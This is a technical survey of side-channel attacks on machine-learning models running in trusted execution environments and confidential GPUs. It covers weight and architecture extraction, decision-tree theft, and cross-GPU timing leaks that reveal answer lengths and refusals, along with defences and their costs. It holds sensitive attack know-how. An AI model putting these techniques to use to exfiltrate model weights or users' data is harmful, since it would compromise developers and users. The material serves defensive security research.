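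The attack recovered all 1,200 numbers. With 20 steps in each search, the average error was 0.8%, and the whole layer needed about 24,000 runs of the network, plus some preparation. Earlier attacks that relied on a model's answers needed around 100 queries per weight, against 20 here. But if the errors in the results table are fractions, as the text implies, the worst at 20 steps was about 450%. At 30 steps the average fell to 0.04% and the worst to 15%, and more steps barely helped. Spielman and colleagues suspect rounding problems in neurons with very small weights.

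Deeper layers were much harder to recover. Spielman and colleagues tried a second network, which multiplies two numbers and has hidden layers of four and eight neurons. They recovered its first layer with even smaller errors, but could not recover the second. An attacker can only reach the second layer by sending values through the first, whose sigmoid activation function outputs only numbers between 0 and 1. That range is often too small to push the next neuron across a boundary. For one neuron in the second layer, they collected 35 boundary points, far more than its five unknowns require, but without the signs they needed to determine the weights. They expect networks with more neurons per layer to be more exposed, since many small values can add up to a large one.

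They also examined the CPU code of several widely used libraries for branches and memory accesses that depend on the data:

| Library and setting | ReLU | Exponential | Sigmoid | Softmax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TensorFlow Microlite in SGX, unoptimised | leaks | leaks | leaks | leaks |
| TensorFlow Microlite in SGX, optimised for size | safe | leaks | leaks | leaks |
| TensorFlow Microlite on Linux, optimised for size | safe | leaks | leaks | leaks |
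| TensorFlow Lite | safe | leaks | safe | safe |
| TensorFlow on a CPU | safe | safe | safe | safe |
| PyTorch | safe | not applicable | leaks | safe with vector instructions |

The "safe" rating for TensorFlow's exponential function is doubtful because, according to the text, the function calls the standard C library directly, and the survey found that library's exponential to leak. The rating also covers only branches and memory addresses. Spielman and colleagues did not measure whether individual instructions take longer for some numbers.

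Libraries that were safe were mostly safe by luck. The first two rows of the table come from the same source code, but the compiler turned ReLU into a conditional move when optimising for size and into a branch otherwise. The larger libraries often use vector instructions, which process several numbers at once and run fastest without branches, so their developers avoided the leak while pursuing speed. PyTorch's softmax has this protection only if the code detects that the processor supports vector instructions. Inside an SGX enclave, that information usually comes from the untrusted host, which could falsely report that the processor lacks support and make the program use the leaky version.

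### What a fixed access pattern reveals about the architecture

Removing every such branch would protect the weights but not the shape of the network. In *DNN Latency Sequencing*, Park, Kong and colleagues (2026) measured how much of the shape an operator can reconstruct. They ran networks in SGX enclaves on a desktop with an Intel Core i7-10700, interrupted execution after each instruction, and recorded how long each instruction took.

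One instruction's duration is almost meaningless, but a long series has recognisable patterns. A convolutional layer calls different functions from a fully connected one, and the number of times a loop repeats often equals the number of filters or outputs. Park and colleagues trained a classifier on traces from 300 random networks for each library and then tested it on 100 others. They assumed that the attacker controls the operating system, can run the network repeatedly, and has a copy of the library and program in the enclave. On average they identified the following share of each network's architecture:

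| Library | Average share identified correctly | Worst network |
|---|---|---|
| Darknet | 97.3% | 75.0% |
| TensorFlow Lite | 96.4% | 68.2% |
| ONNX Runtime | 93.6% | 65.5% |

Park and colleagues always identified the number of layers correctly. They had the most difficulty with pooling layers, which shrink an image by summarising small patches of it. On Darknet, they identified the patch size correctly only 71% of the time. All the networks were convolutional, a type common in image recognition.

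The attack recovered no weights, but the architecture it revealed has some value to an attacker. Park and colleagues used it to build stand-in models, then altered images slightly to fool those models. In one test, the altered images also fooled the original network 57.8% of the time, compared with 34.0% for images made using stand-ins with the best-performing well-known architecture they tried.

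This result is consistent with the premise that memory accesses don't depend on the weights, because the premise allows them to depend on the architecture. That dependence also means that rewriting the branches does little to prevent the attack. Park and colleagues note that their method relies on long series of instructions rather than on particular secret-dependent branches. Hiding the architecture too would require something like Obfuscuro.

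### Decision trees, where the path is the secret

Some machine-learning models are less regular than neural networks. A decision tree, common in credit scoring and medicine, applies a series of tests to its input. It might first test whether a patient's age is above 50, then move to one of two further tests depending on the result, and continue until it reaches a prediction. Training determines the tests, their thresholds and their order, which together make up the model. Programs usually implement each test as a branch, so the operator can see the path through the tree directly.

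*TrEEStealer* (Sander, Rabich and colleagues, 2026) showed how much this gives away. The researchers assumed an attacker who controls the operating system (for SGX) or the hypervisor (for AMD's SEV-SNP) and can send queries to the model as a customer. They trained trees with 17 to 469 nodes on ten public datasets. After 55 to 20,632 queries, their reconstructed trees gave the same predictions as the originals on all the test data. An older attack that used only the predictions did so for only one of the ten datasets.

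These accuracy figures come from a test of the reconstruction algorithm alone. Sander and colleagues then demonstrated the complete attack on an Intel Xeon 6 processor with SGX and an AMD EPYC 7763 with SEV-SNP. The SGX version used the processor's record of recent branches, which survives when the enclave exits. That record is short, so for the mlpack library the attack could follow trees only up to eleven levels deep, and six of the ten trees were deeper.

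Vulnerability also depended here on how the code was compiled. The SGX attack needed a particular pair of jumps. In OpenCV, a widely used image-processing library, Sander and colleagues found that pair only when they built the library for debugging. One of OpenCV's two release builds was still vulnerable on AMD. In mlpack, most of the optimised builds from the Clang compiler contained the pair, but none of those from GCC did.

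A tree can be made oblivious by evaluating every question on every run and using masks to select the final answer, as in the scan of the eight-entry table. One of the trees in the study has 226 questions and a depth of 19, so an oblivious version would evaluate all 226, while the ordinary program evaluates at most about 19. A dense neural network doesn't need this kind of extra work, because it already uses all its weights on every run.

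### From a thousand weights to hundreds of billions

The layer that Spielman and colleagues recovered had 1,200 weights and biases. A model with 200 billion weights is more than 160 million times larger. Coqueret, Carbone and colleagues (2024) extracted a network with 1.7 million parameters with the help of side channels, nearly double the previous record, but the 200-billion-weight model is still over 100,000 times larger. The timing leak in AMX yielded 76.8 bits per hour. At that rate, learning only which of a trillion weights are zero would take about 1.5 million years.

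Adnan Siraj Rakin, who has published attacks on model weights, reached a similar conclusion in 2026 on the blog Computer Architecture Today. Rakin wrote that side channels have often revealed architectures, but that no existing one can recover the parameters of models with billions of weights in a scalable and predictable way. He expects coarser facts, such as how many weights are zero or how many bits each weight uses, to leak more easily because hardware increasingly uses optimizations that depend on them.

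Language models present other obstacles besides their size. Spielman and colleagues needed to feed arbitrary numbers into the first layer, but a customer of a language model submits text, which the program converts into rows of a fixed table. Many models also rescale the numbers between layers. Spielman and colleagues acknowledge that this normalisation might rule out their fast search and leave only a slower one that recovers part of the weights.

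The hardware also differs. Large models do their multiplications and activation functions on GPUs, with separate code that the library survey did not cover, while Spielman, Park and Sander and their colleagues all interrupted or observed programs on a CPU. *BarraCUDA* (2023) reports recovering weights from GPUs, but only on small NVIDIA Jetson boards and by measuring electromagnetic emissions beside the chip. According to the paper, earlier side-channel attacks on GPUs had recovered only the architecture.

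There is good evidence that ordinary machine-learning code can break the independence premise and that running it in a TEE does not fix this, but very weak evidence that anyone could obtain a large language model's weights this way. On the CPU, the key that decrypts the weights may be a more realistic target. Spielman and colleagues point out that researchers have repeatedly used SGX-Step to reconstruct cryptographic keys.

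### Published countermeasures

The most direct remedy is to remove the branches. Grover and colleagues found that nearly every branch in a neural network determines only whether a variable is assigned a value. This allowed them to build a tool that automatically finds the branches and replaces them with conditional moves. Across eleven networks with up to tens of millions of weights, their complete system had an average overhead of 17.18%. Spielman and colleagues recommend the same techniques, including well-vetted vector code, and want machine-learning libraries to adopt the standards that cryptographic libraries already follow. They reject general-purpose oblivious RAM for this purpose because of its overhead.

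Other measures make a leak harder to exploit but leave the branch in place. A service can reject extreme inputs, limit the number of queries or look for suspicious ones. Sander and colleagues doubt that this will stop an attack like theirs, since a public service must accept many queries. Withholding the model's confidence scores does not help either, because their attack never used them.

Intel's defence against single-stepping is AEX-Notify, an SGX extension that loads selected pages in advance each time an enclave resumes, so that an attacker can no longer reliably stop the enclave after one instruction. Developers have to opt in, and only recent processors support it. Park and colleagues recommend it against their own attack, but found that Intel's development kit supported it and most other popular SGX frameworks did not. Spielman and colleagues do not consider it a complete defence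 because it leaves page faults visible.

On AMD processors up to the Zen 5 generation, the hypervisor can read a confidential virtual machine's performance counters, which Sander and colleagues used to follow branches. AMD has proposed a feature that may limit this, but it is not yet widely deployed. Another AMD feature, SecureTSC, gives the virtual machine a trustworthy clock, so it can detect single-stepping from unusually frequent interruptions but cannot prevent it.

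Intel makes developers of SGX programs responsible for avoiding memory accesses that depend on secrets. A developer who wants to protect model weights therefore has to inspect the machine code of every activation function, and inspect it again after changing the compiler or its settings.

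## What a confidential GPU hides and what stays visible

A server's operator can observe a GPU most easily by watching the host memory that holds data on its way to the GPU and the PCIe bus that connects the CPU to the GPU. Until NVIDIA added confidential computing to its GPUs, model weights crossed that bus unencrypted.

In 2021, Zhu, Cheng and colleagues rebuilt neural networks from bus traffic in an attack called Hermes. They claim "lossless inference accuracy" in their paper's title, meaning that the copies predicted as well as the originals. Data-oblivious code would not have helped, because the attacker read the values directly instead of inferring them from addresses. Gu and colleagues cite Hermes and an earlier attack, DeepSniffer (2020), as evidence that someone who taps the memory and PCIe buses can reconstruct a model. They add that encryption on both buses now makes this harder.

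### From power-on to loaded weights

NVIDIA introduced GPU confidential computing with its Hopper generation, which includes the H100, and kept it in Blackwell, which includes the B200 and B300. It requires a confidential virtual machine, which gets exclusive use of one or more whole GPUs. The virtual machine holds the weights before they reach the GPU and has full control over the GPU's configuration, so an attacker who breaks into the virtual machine also defeats the GPU's protection.

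Nertney and Mandakolathur (2025), in *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*, outline how such a system starts. Gu and colleagues filled in much of the detail by tracing NVIDIA's drivers on an H100:

1. An administrator switches the GPU to confidential mode. The setting takes effect at the next reset.
2. The GPU boots in stages. Small processors inside it check NVIDIA's signature on each piece of firmware before that firmware runs.
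3. A firewall in the GPU blocks the host from most of the control registers and from the compute protected region, the large part of GPU memory that will hold the weights.
4. NVIDIA's driver in the virtual machine and the firmware in the GPU agree on a shared secret, using a key exchange that is safe even if the host reads every message. On an H100 they derive 44 keys from it, with separate keys for different engines, directions and levels of privilege.
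5. The GPU produces an attestation report with 64 records, most importantly hashes of its firmware and configuration. It signs the report with a key that derives from a secret burned into the chip at the factory.
6. Software in the virtual machine checks the signature, asks NVIDIA whether it has revoked any of the certificates, and compares the hashes with reference values that NVIDIA publishes. Only if everything matches does the GPU accept programs.

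The developer's key service can then release the key to the weights. According to NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down*, the company also runs a service that checks the CPU's and the GPU's evidence together. The developer therefore has to trust NVIDIA for the chip, the firmware, the reference values and possibly the check itself. The developer also has to trust that nobody can forge the report, although attackers with physical access have done so.

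The virtual machine then decrypts the weights file in its private memory. The GPU cannot read that memory, so the driver encrypts the weights again with one of the new keys and places them in a staging buffer, also called a bounce buffer. This buffer is in ordinary memory that the virtual machine, the GPU and the host can all read. A copy engine in the GPU fetches the ciphertext, checks that nobody has changed it, and decrypts it into the protected region. Results return by the same route in reverse.

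The cipher on this route is AES-GCM with 256-bit keys. It mixes a counter into each message, so identical blocks of weights produce different ciphertexts and an observer cannot tell that they match. The receiver keeps its own count and rejects any message that someone records and resends.

Inside the GPU, the compute engines work on unencrypted weights. Once an engine has accessed the protected region, the hardware stops it from accessing memory outside that region, and a copy engine encrypts any data that leaves. The GPU deletes the keys and wipes the region before the host regains access to the memory.

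NVIDIA also disables the GPU's performance counters in this mode, because they could reveal what a program is doing. A developer mode keeps the encryption but turns the counters back on. The attestation report shows which mode is active, so a key service can refuse to send weights to a GPU in developer mode.

A newer design, Trusted I/O, lets the GPU read the virtual machine's private memory over an encrypted PCIe link, without a staging buffer. It needs support from the CPU, the GPU and the operating system. Gu and colleagues note that version 590 of NVIDIA's driver still used staging buffers on both Hopper and Blackwell, and that Linux gained its first support for the encrypted link in February 2026.

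When a model is too large for one GPU, the GPUs that share it exchange partial results over NVLink, NVIDIA's direct connection between them. Hopper leaves this traffic unencrypted for speed. All eight GPUs in the server must belong to the same virtual machine, which keeps other customers off the link, but someone who taps the wiring could read partial results, which depend on both the weights and the users' inputs. Blackwell encrypts NVLink traffic among up to eight GPUs, and NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* advertises confidential computing across a whole rack for the later Vera Rubin NVL72.

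### Whether Blackwell encrypts its memory

*Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek, Copik and colleagues, 2025) points out that the weights are unencrypted in the H100's HBM. The firewall keeps the host's software out, so encryption would matter mainly against someone who taps the connection between the memory and the processor. Both are in the same package, under protective layers. Gu and colleagues leave such attacks out of their threat model because opening the package is difficult and likely to destroy the chip.

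Sources disagree about whether Blackwell GPUs encrypt HBM. Chrapek and colleagues write that the B100, an early Blackwell model, does, but they cite no source and did not test a B100, which no cloud provider then offered in confidential mode. In *How does NVIDIA Confidential Computing impact inference and training performance?*, Verma and Drean (2026) write that the hardware encrypts the CPU's memory, the PCIe link and, from Blackwell onwards, NVLink, but leaves data in the GPU's cores and HBM unencrypted. They work at Tinfoil, a company that runs models on confidential GPUs, and measured the performance of both H200s and B300s.

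*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026), which studies the B200, is less consistent. Its list of encrypted boundaries omits HBM, the GPU's main memory, but its introduction says that weights stay encrypted "in GPU memory". Both teams measured speed and assumed the security worked, so neither examined what the memory chips hold.

NVIDIA's documents don't make clear whether Blackwell GPUs encrypt their HBM. The white paper by Nertney and Mandakolathur covers Blackwell and presents NVLink encryption as a change from Hopper, but it doesn't mention HBM encryption. One passage refers to keys that encrypt "the virtual machine and GPU memories", but this wording is too vague to count as a specification. NVIDIA's article on Blackwell security also describes NVLink encryption and doesn't mention HBM.

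Verma and Drean's account is the more specific of the two, and NVIDIA would probably have mentioned encrypted HBM when it announced encrypted NVLink if it had both. A developer should assume that the weights are unencrypted in a B200's or B300's memory until NVIDIA says otherwise. Encrypting HBM would hide the values in it but not the addresses, so the case for oblivious execution hardly depends on whether these GPUs encrypt it.

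### Six paths between the virtual machine and the GPU

Gu and colleagues checked whether data really stays protected on its way across the bus. They assigned one H100 to a confidential virtual machine on a server with AMD EPYC 9634 processors, added logging to the open-source parts of NVIDIA's drivers, and inspected the shared memory from the hypervisor, as a hostile operator could. They identified six paths:

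| Path | What it carries | What the host can still observe or alter |
|---|---|---|
| Commands to the GPU's management processor | Requests to set up and manage the GPU | Queue positions, sequence numbers and message lengths; it can alter the queue positions |
| Memory transfers through that processor | Blocks that the driver reads or writes in protected memory | Timing that separates large transfers from small ones |
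| Memory faults | Encrypted reports of failed accesses | When a new fault occurs |
| Unified virtual memory | Pages that move between CPU and GPU memory | The queue and completion signals of one set-up channel |
| Memory scrubbing | Orders to erase freed memory | The orders themselves and the completion signals; it can alter the signals |
| CUDA, NVIDIA's platform for GPU programs | Weights, users' data, program code and launch settings | Unknown |

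On the first path, the driver encrypts the content of each command but leaves its header readable. When a message takes up more than one slot in the queue, an observer can identify the type of command with high accuracy. The host can also reorder, repeat or skip commands whose content it cannot read by changing the queue positions. These are housekeeping commands, and Gu and colleagues don't report learning anything about a model from them.

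For the second path, they timed all 4,394 transfers during one virtual machine's lifetime. Transfers of 8 to 256 bytes took about the same time, while those of 4,096 bytes took clearly longer. An observer can therefore tell a large transfer from a small one. This matters little for weights because they normally travel through the copy engines and their sizes follow from the architecture.

The gap in memory scrubbing comes from a hardware limitation. The security processor that erases memory can decrypt and verify messages but cannot encrypt them, so it sends its replies unprotected. Gu and colleagues could not find out why NVIDIA built it that way.

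They also tested the firewall by reading the H100's whole 16-megabyte register space from the host, four bytes at a time. With confidential mode off, 7.94% of about 4.2 million reads returned a value other than zero. With it on, 1,042 reads (0.02%) did, and nearly all the others returned zero. NVIDIA keeps some registers open so that the host can manage the GPU, but it publishes no description of them, so it is unclear what those 1,042 values reveal. The zeros are also ambiguous, because a blocked register looks the same as an address with no register.

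The sixth path carries the weights. Gu and colleagues could examine this path the least, because NVIDIA does not publish the source code of the CUDA software that moves the weights and launches the programs. They intercepted calls to OpenSSL, a common encryption library, and saw which keys the software used. From this they inferred that it encrypts bulk data, an inference they label "reasoned speculation".

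Asad and Grunseid later supplied better evidence on a B200. They copied 8.25 gibibytes from the GPU to the CPU and counted 17,505 calls to OpenSSL's decryption function. These calls covered 8.44 gibibytes, slightly more than the whole transfer, which strongly suggests that the software encrypts all bulk data in that direction. The test doesn't show whether smaller structures, such as the settings that accompany each program launch, are also encrypted.

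Gu and colleagues reported all their findings to NVIDIA's security team, but the paper records no reply. The researchers recommend encrypting the headers as well, and making transfer timing either constant or noisy. In their talk slides, they concluded that the system "secures bulk data, but not always the context around it".

During normal service, the operator can see mostly the timing of transfers between the CPU and GPU. Verma and Drean report that at each step of text generation, the CPU sends small updates to the GPU and receives the new token, a few kilobytes in all. An operator watching the staging buffer could probably estimate how many steps a request takes, which depends on the length of the answer.

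The number of commands per step depends on the architecture and the software. Asad and Grunseid's simplified test model, with 36 layers, needed about 181 program launches per step. When they recorded the whole step in advance as a CUDA graph, the CPU could start it with a single command. It is hard to establish whether the host can count launches, because the code is closed. If it can, this common optimisation also hides most of them.

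### A timing channel between neighbouring GPUs

The observer may also be a customer who rents a different GPU in the same server. *A Footprint-Sensitive Cross-GPU Timing Channel Through the Shared Host Memory Subsystem* (Song, Cao and colleagues, 2026) showed that such a customer can learn about a neighbour's language model without administrator rights, physical access or any contact with the model.

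Both GPUs share the same host memory and memory controller. The attacker's program repeatedly reads its own buffer there and times the reads. When the victim's GPU writes to many different pages of host memory, the hardware that translates its addresses apparently has to read tables in that memory more often, and the attacker's reads slow down. In a controlled test at 4 gigabytes per second, writes spread over many pages delayed the reads by 80 nanoseconds more than writes to a few pages. The delay disappeared when Song and colleagues switched address translation off and returned when they switched it back on.

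The length of the slowdown indicates how long the model takes to generate an answer. Song and colleagues calibrated on one run of the victim's program, then ranked the answers from a new run by length. Their ranking had a correlation of 0.99 with the true ranking, where 1 is a perfect match. They got similar figures for five models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters.

Those figures apply only when the attacker can tell where one request ends and the next begins. With the three larger models in the test, the attacker could do this in six of nine runs. It failed when requests overlapped or came within a second of each other, as they do on a busy service. Song and colleagues also set the answer lengths themselves in the main tests. When they let a model decide when to stop, the correlation fell to between 0.71 and 0.80.

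The same signal can reveal whether the model refused a request, if its refusals are shorter than its answers. The best result was a balanced accuracy of 0.955, in a test of 44 prompts on a model with half a billion parameters. Balanced accuracy is the average of the success rates on refusals and on answers, so guessing gives 0.5. A 14-billion-parameter model from the same family gave 0.65 and 0.82 in two runs, and the third run failed. The attack was unreliable on Llama-3.1-8B and failed to detect refusals on Mistral-7B, which answered most of the forbidden questions at full length.

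The attack also requires sustained traffic from the GPU to host memory. In the vulnerable test set-ups, part of the model stayed in host memory. Song and colleagues also tried a production system, vLLM with LMCache, which moves only temporary data to host memory, in short bursts. In all four configurations they tested, the attacker did no better than chance. In a separate sweep with artificial traffic, they found no leak below an average of about 2 gigabytes per second.

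The channel exposes users' data but is a poor way to obtain the weights, because weights travel towards the GPU and controlled tests showed that the signal came from data leaving it. In one test, the victim's GPU received about 8 gigabytes of weights per second from host memory and sent back about 1 gigabyte of intermediate results. In the controlled tests, traffic towards the GPU changed the attacker's reading times by no more than 3 nanoseconds, however much memory it covered.

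It is also uncertain whether the attack works against a confidential GPU. Song and colleagues list no confidential virtual machine in their set-up, and they found no signal when transfers went through a bounce buffer, which is how NVIDIA's confidential mode currently moves data. Encryption would not stop the attack, because the attacker never reads the victim's data. A developer whose model fills every GPU in a server has no other GPU customer on that server to worry about. Other developers can ask for a server that puts different customers on separate memory controllers, which nearly eliminated the signal.

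### Which observables depend on the weights

Researchers have shown, in Hermes and similar attacks, that the unencrypted contents of the bus depend on the weights. Confidential mode encrypts those contents, and researchers have not shown such a dependence for anything else an outsider can observe on these links. On the H100, Gu and colleagues could still see message headers, the approximate size of some transfers, and the times of faults and erasures, but they did not link any of these to the values of a model's weights. Song and colleagues' signal followed the length of the answer, which is affected by the weights but mostly reflects the user's request.

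The addresses a program uses inside the GPU affect how long it runs, even though they do not cross the bus. Han and Talbot (2026), in *Dissecting the GPU Load/Store Unit and Exposing Its Security Risks*, measured this on three generations of NVIDIA GPUs, including the H100. When threads that run together need different words from the same memory bank, the H100 serves them in turn, and each extra turn adds two clock cycles. Han and Talbot recovered a complete 128-bit AES key from such delays because the AES program they attacked looks up table entries at positions that depend on the key. A dense layer reads its weights at fixed addresses, so two models of the same shape cause the same delays. GPU code that uses a secret as an index would not have that protection.

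This evidence supports the limited-view premise for an operator who relies on software, but it is incomplete. The direct test of whether the host's view is independent of the weights would be to run two models with the same architecture but different weights on a confidential GPU and see whether the host can tell them apart. Neither Gu and colleagues nor Song and colleagues did this. The unencrypted NVLink traffic on Hopper certainly depends on the weights, as do detailed measurements of power or electromagnetic emissions at the chip, but an operator needs physical access to obtain either.

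## Oblivious execution on accelerators and its cost

NVIDIA's confidential mode encrypts the traffic between the CPU and the GPU but does not put it on a fixed schedule. An operator who cannot read any of it can still record when it flows and roughly how much there is. To make that record independent of every secret, a developer would have to fix more than the addresses inside each kernel, as programmers call the small programs that a GPU runs one after another:

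| Property | Why it varies in ordinary service | What would fix it |
|---|---|---|
| Order and number of kernels | The software picks different kernels for different input lengths, or stops early | The same public sequence at every step |
| Size and time of transfers | Prompts and answers differ in length, and kernels wait for data | Messages of one size, sent at fixed times |
| Memory footprint | Longer requests need more temporary data | A constant amount of memory in use |
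| Expert routing | The router picks experts for each token | All experts run, or each handles a fixed number of tokens |
| Batch shape | Requests arrive irregularly | Padding to a public maximum |

Most of this variation comes from the users' requests. In a dense model, the weights affect the traffic mainly by determining when the answer ends, and perhaps through small differences in how long kernels run. A developer who wants to protect only the weights therefore needs less than the full table, but most published systems were built to protect users' data.

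### Telekine's fixed stream of commands

The running times of kernels can reveal what a network is processing. In *Telekine*, Hunt, Jia and colleagues (2020) timed the layers of an image-recognition network from the CPU, as a malicious operating system could. They then trained a second model to predict each picture's category from the timings. It was right 78% of the time with two categories, and better than chance with more. They did not try to recover weights, but if running times vary with the numbers inside a network, they could also differ between two models of the same shape.

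Telekine removes this signal by sending commands to the GPU on a timetable. The application and the GPU's programming library run on a computer that the user trusts, outside the cloud. The cloud server's CPU only relays encrypted messages. The system works as follows:

1. The library turns everything the application asks of the GPU into two kinds of command: launching a kernel and copying data.
2. It keeps launches, copies to the GPU and copies from the GPU in separate queues, because an observer can tell them apart.
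3. It pads every launch to 320 bytes, and splits or pads every copy to a standard size.
4. It sends a fixed number of commands at fixed intervals. For neural networks, this was 512 launches every 15 milliseconds, and one megabyte in each direction every 30 milliseconds.
5. When a queue is empty, it sends launches that do nothing or copies of dummy data.

Kernels often have to wait for data, and on an ordinary system the wait leaves a visible gap in the traffic. Telekine moves the waiting onto the GPU. It marks each block of data with a tag, and a small kernel delays the real computation until the right tag arrives. Telekine also copies the output buffer back at every scheduled time, whether or not the computation has finished, and the user's computer checks the tag to see whether the result is ready.

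The design needs a GPU with its own TEE, and in 2020 nobody sold one. Hunt and colleagues used ordinary AMD Radeon RX Vega 64 cards and simulated the overhead of the missing protection by decrypting launch commands on the relay. They also wrote that the GPU must accept new commands at a steady rate while a kernel is running, support empty launches, and conceal from the CPU when a kernel finishes. It must also keep other customers' programs from running at the same time and switch off its performance counters. NVIDIA's confidential mode meets the last two requirements, but it is unclear whether it conceals when each kernel finishes.

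Hunt and colleagues measured training times over a simulated network with a 10-millisecond round trip, adding one part of the system at a time. The figures are multiples of the time on an unprotected local GPU:

| Network | GPU over the network | With encryption added | With the fixed schedule added |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet | 1.10 | 1.15 | 1.19 |
| InceptionV3 | 1.06 | 1.07 | 1.10 |
| DenseNet | 1.13 | 1.16 | 1.22 |

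The schedule added only 3 to 6 percentage points of overhead. Most of the rest came from the distance between the user's computer and the GPU. With a 50-millisecond round trip, DenseNet took 2.09 times as long as the baseline.

With the protection, ResNet took 273 milliseconds to process a single image, compared with 20 on an unprotected server over the same simulated network. The other two models took similar times, 259 and 248 milliseconds, so most of that time probably went on network trips and waiting for the next scheduled command. With 256 images per batch, the overhead fell to between 19% and 23%. Over a real connection between Austin and Dallas, batches of 64 took at most 8% longer than without the protection.

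Telekine's timetable does not hide the kind of work being done. Different kinds use different schedules, so the operator can tell machine learning from graph processing. Developers have to decide whether to disguise an application's total running time. A long computation might also leak information by delaying the kernels that encrypt outgoing data, although Hunt and colleagues saw no such leak in their tests.

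A more basic obstacle to running a large language model with Telekine is that it sends data between GPUs through the user's computer, and GPUs that share a large model often exchange partial results at every layer. Hunt and colleagues left direct GPU-to-GPU copies at a fixed rate for future work.

### Table lookups and memory footprints

A schedule for commands does not hide the addresses that a program reads. In a language model, the clearest example is looking up each token's row in the embedding table. Umar, Marathe and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Memory Side-Channel Protection for Embedding Generation in Machine Learning*, first showed that the leak is real. They ran a table of 256 rows in an SGX enclave on an Intel Ice Lake server. By timing the shared cache from another core, they learned which row the program had read. The attacker knew the table's physical address, which a malicious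 operating system can find.

Their remedy, published as SecEmb, computes the row instead of looking it up. The program applies many simple hash formulas to the token's number, scales the results to between −1 and 1, and feeds them to a small neural network, whose output replaces the row. Every token requires the same arithmetic at the same memory addresses. For a version of GPT-2 with 355 million weights, they used 2,048 hash formulas and a four-layer network.

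Umar and colleagues compared this method with scanning the table and with two forms of ORAM. Circuit ORAM is a relative of Path ORAM that needs less work from the client. The times are for the whole model, in milliseconds, with one request at a time:

| Method | Reading a 256-token prompt | Producing each further token |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary lookup, which leaks | 183.7 | 37.2 |
| Computed embedding | 190.0 | 38.9 |
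| Circuit ORAM | 250.8 | 38.6 |
| Scan of the whole table | 534.7 | 57.1 |
| Path ORAM | 3,355.5 | 51.5 |

Computing the embedding added an overhead of 3% to 5% here. It also made the model slightly worse. After further training of the whole model, its perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts the next token, was 15.0, compared with 14.6 for the version with an embedding table.

All these tests ran on a CPU inside an SGX enclave, and the method hides users' words rather than the model's weights. Umar and colleagues treat the model's other layers as oblivious, except for the step that picks the most likely next token. They estimate that protecting this step would add less than 0.4% overhead. Their assumption about the other layers is optimistic, because Spielman and colleagues found leaks in common libraries' activation functions.

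Li, Li and Gao (2023), in *Secure MLaaS with Temper*, also worked on CPUs. They split a network among several SGX enclaves and made both the processing and the transfers between enclaves independent of users' data. Their system took up to about 2.1 times as long as unprotected execution, but this figure includes the slowdown from SGX as well as from obliviousness.

A timing channel between neighbouring GPUs can also leak how much host memory a GPU program uses. Song and colleagues tested two defences against it. One used separate memory controllers for the two customers' GPUs, which cut the victim's effect on the attacker's read times from hundreds of nanoseconds to less than one nanosecond.

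The other defence, footprint flattening, makes the victim touch the same amount of host memory whatever it is doing. Song and colleagues scored how well an attacker could distinguish a small footprint from a large one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The score fell from 0.94 without padding to 0.76 with 64 mebibytes of padding and 0.53 with 256. With the larger padding, even an attacker who retrained against the defence did no better than chance. These results come from about 33 trials per condition.

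Flattening alone is not enough, because the signal from a large footprint still varies with the victim's transfer rate. The victim would also have to keep that rate constant, as Telekine does. Song and colleagues have not measured how either defence affects speed or energy use.

### What isolation costs on Hopper and Blackwell

Published overheads for confidential GPUs are mostly low, but they reflect isolation alone. On the Hopper H100, Chrapek and colleagues measured a 4% to 8% loss in throughput, which shrank as batches and inputs grew. They also ran Llama 2 models on Intel CPUs, where a TDX virtual machine was 5.5% to 10.7% slower than bare metal. Part of that slowdown came from virtualization, since TDX was 3% to 7% slower than an ordinary virtual machine.

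Asad and Grunseid, who published their study through the company Confidential.ai, traced the overhead on Blackwell's B200 to its sources. They ran the same software on the same server with the protection on and off:

| Source of cost | Protection off | Protection on | Where it matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Submitting one kernel | 3.45 microseconds | 15.7 microseconds | Every step of text generation |
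| Copying from CPU to GPU | 51.6 gigabytes per second | 3.5 gigabytes per second | Loading the weights |
| Bulk traffic between GPUs | Full bandwidth | About 10% to 18% less | Models split across GPUs |
| Short write to another GPU | 3.7 microseconds | 14.5 microseconds | Sending tokens to experts |

The GPU's arithmetic barely slowed. Copying data into the GPU slowed the most, although another of the tests reached about 10 gigabytes per second with protection on. At 3.5 gigabytes per second, filling a B200's 183 gigabytes of usable memory takes about 52 seconds, compared with under 4 without protection. This delay occurs once, when the service loads the model.

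Submitting kernels takes extra time at every step. In a test with a 9-billion-parameter model and the serving program vLLM, each step involved about 185 submissions. Each submission took roughly 12 microseconds longer, which added about 2.3 milliseconds to a step that had taken 4.5. Recording a whole step as a CUDA graph removes nearly all of this delay. In Asad and Grunseid's simplified model, protection made a step 2.41 times as long when the CPU submitted every kernel separately, but only 1.04 times as long with a complete graph.

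Serving programs normally copy each new token back to the CPU while the GPU starts on the next step. In confidential mode, the standard version of one such program, SGLang, had to wait for the copy to finish, which reduced the throughput of a model with 8 billion parameters by 34% to 39%. With modified software that restores the overlap, the typical loss on a single GPU was around 1% or less, though these tests used a different model.

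Traffic between GPUs is harder to avoid. When serving MiniMax-M2.7, a mixture-of-experts model, with fairly short prompts and long answers, performance fell by about 1.5% on four GPUs and about 3% on eight. With answers of only 256 tokens, the loss rose to about 14%, because reading the prompt requires a lot of communication between GPUs. For training on eight GPUs, the loss was 10% to 13%.

In all these tests the software sent commands when they were ready and stopped when the answer was complete. None of the percentages includes the overhead of dummy commands, padded transfers or a constant memory footprint. The nearest measurement of a fixed schedule's overhead is Hunt and colleagues' 3 to 6 percentage points, but that comes from image networks on old AMD cards, so it would be wrong to add it to the Blackwell figures. CUDA graphs might reduce the overhead by leaving fewer launches to schedule,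 but the developer would still have to make each interval long enough for the slowest step.

### Hiding which experts run

Full obliviousness would remove the computation that a mixture-of-experts model saves by running only a few experts per token. Suppose a layer has 256 experts and its router sends each token to 8 of them. The simplest way to hide the choice is to run all 256 and use a mask to discard 248 of the results. This multiplies the arithmetic in the experts by 256 / 8 = 32.

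Real models have similar ratios. MiniMax-M2.7 uses 6 billion of its 228.7 billion parameters for each token, and Qwen3.5-397B uses 17 billion of its 397 billion. If every expert ran for every token, the first model would use about 38 times as many weights per token, and the second about 23 times as many.

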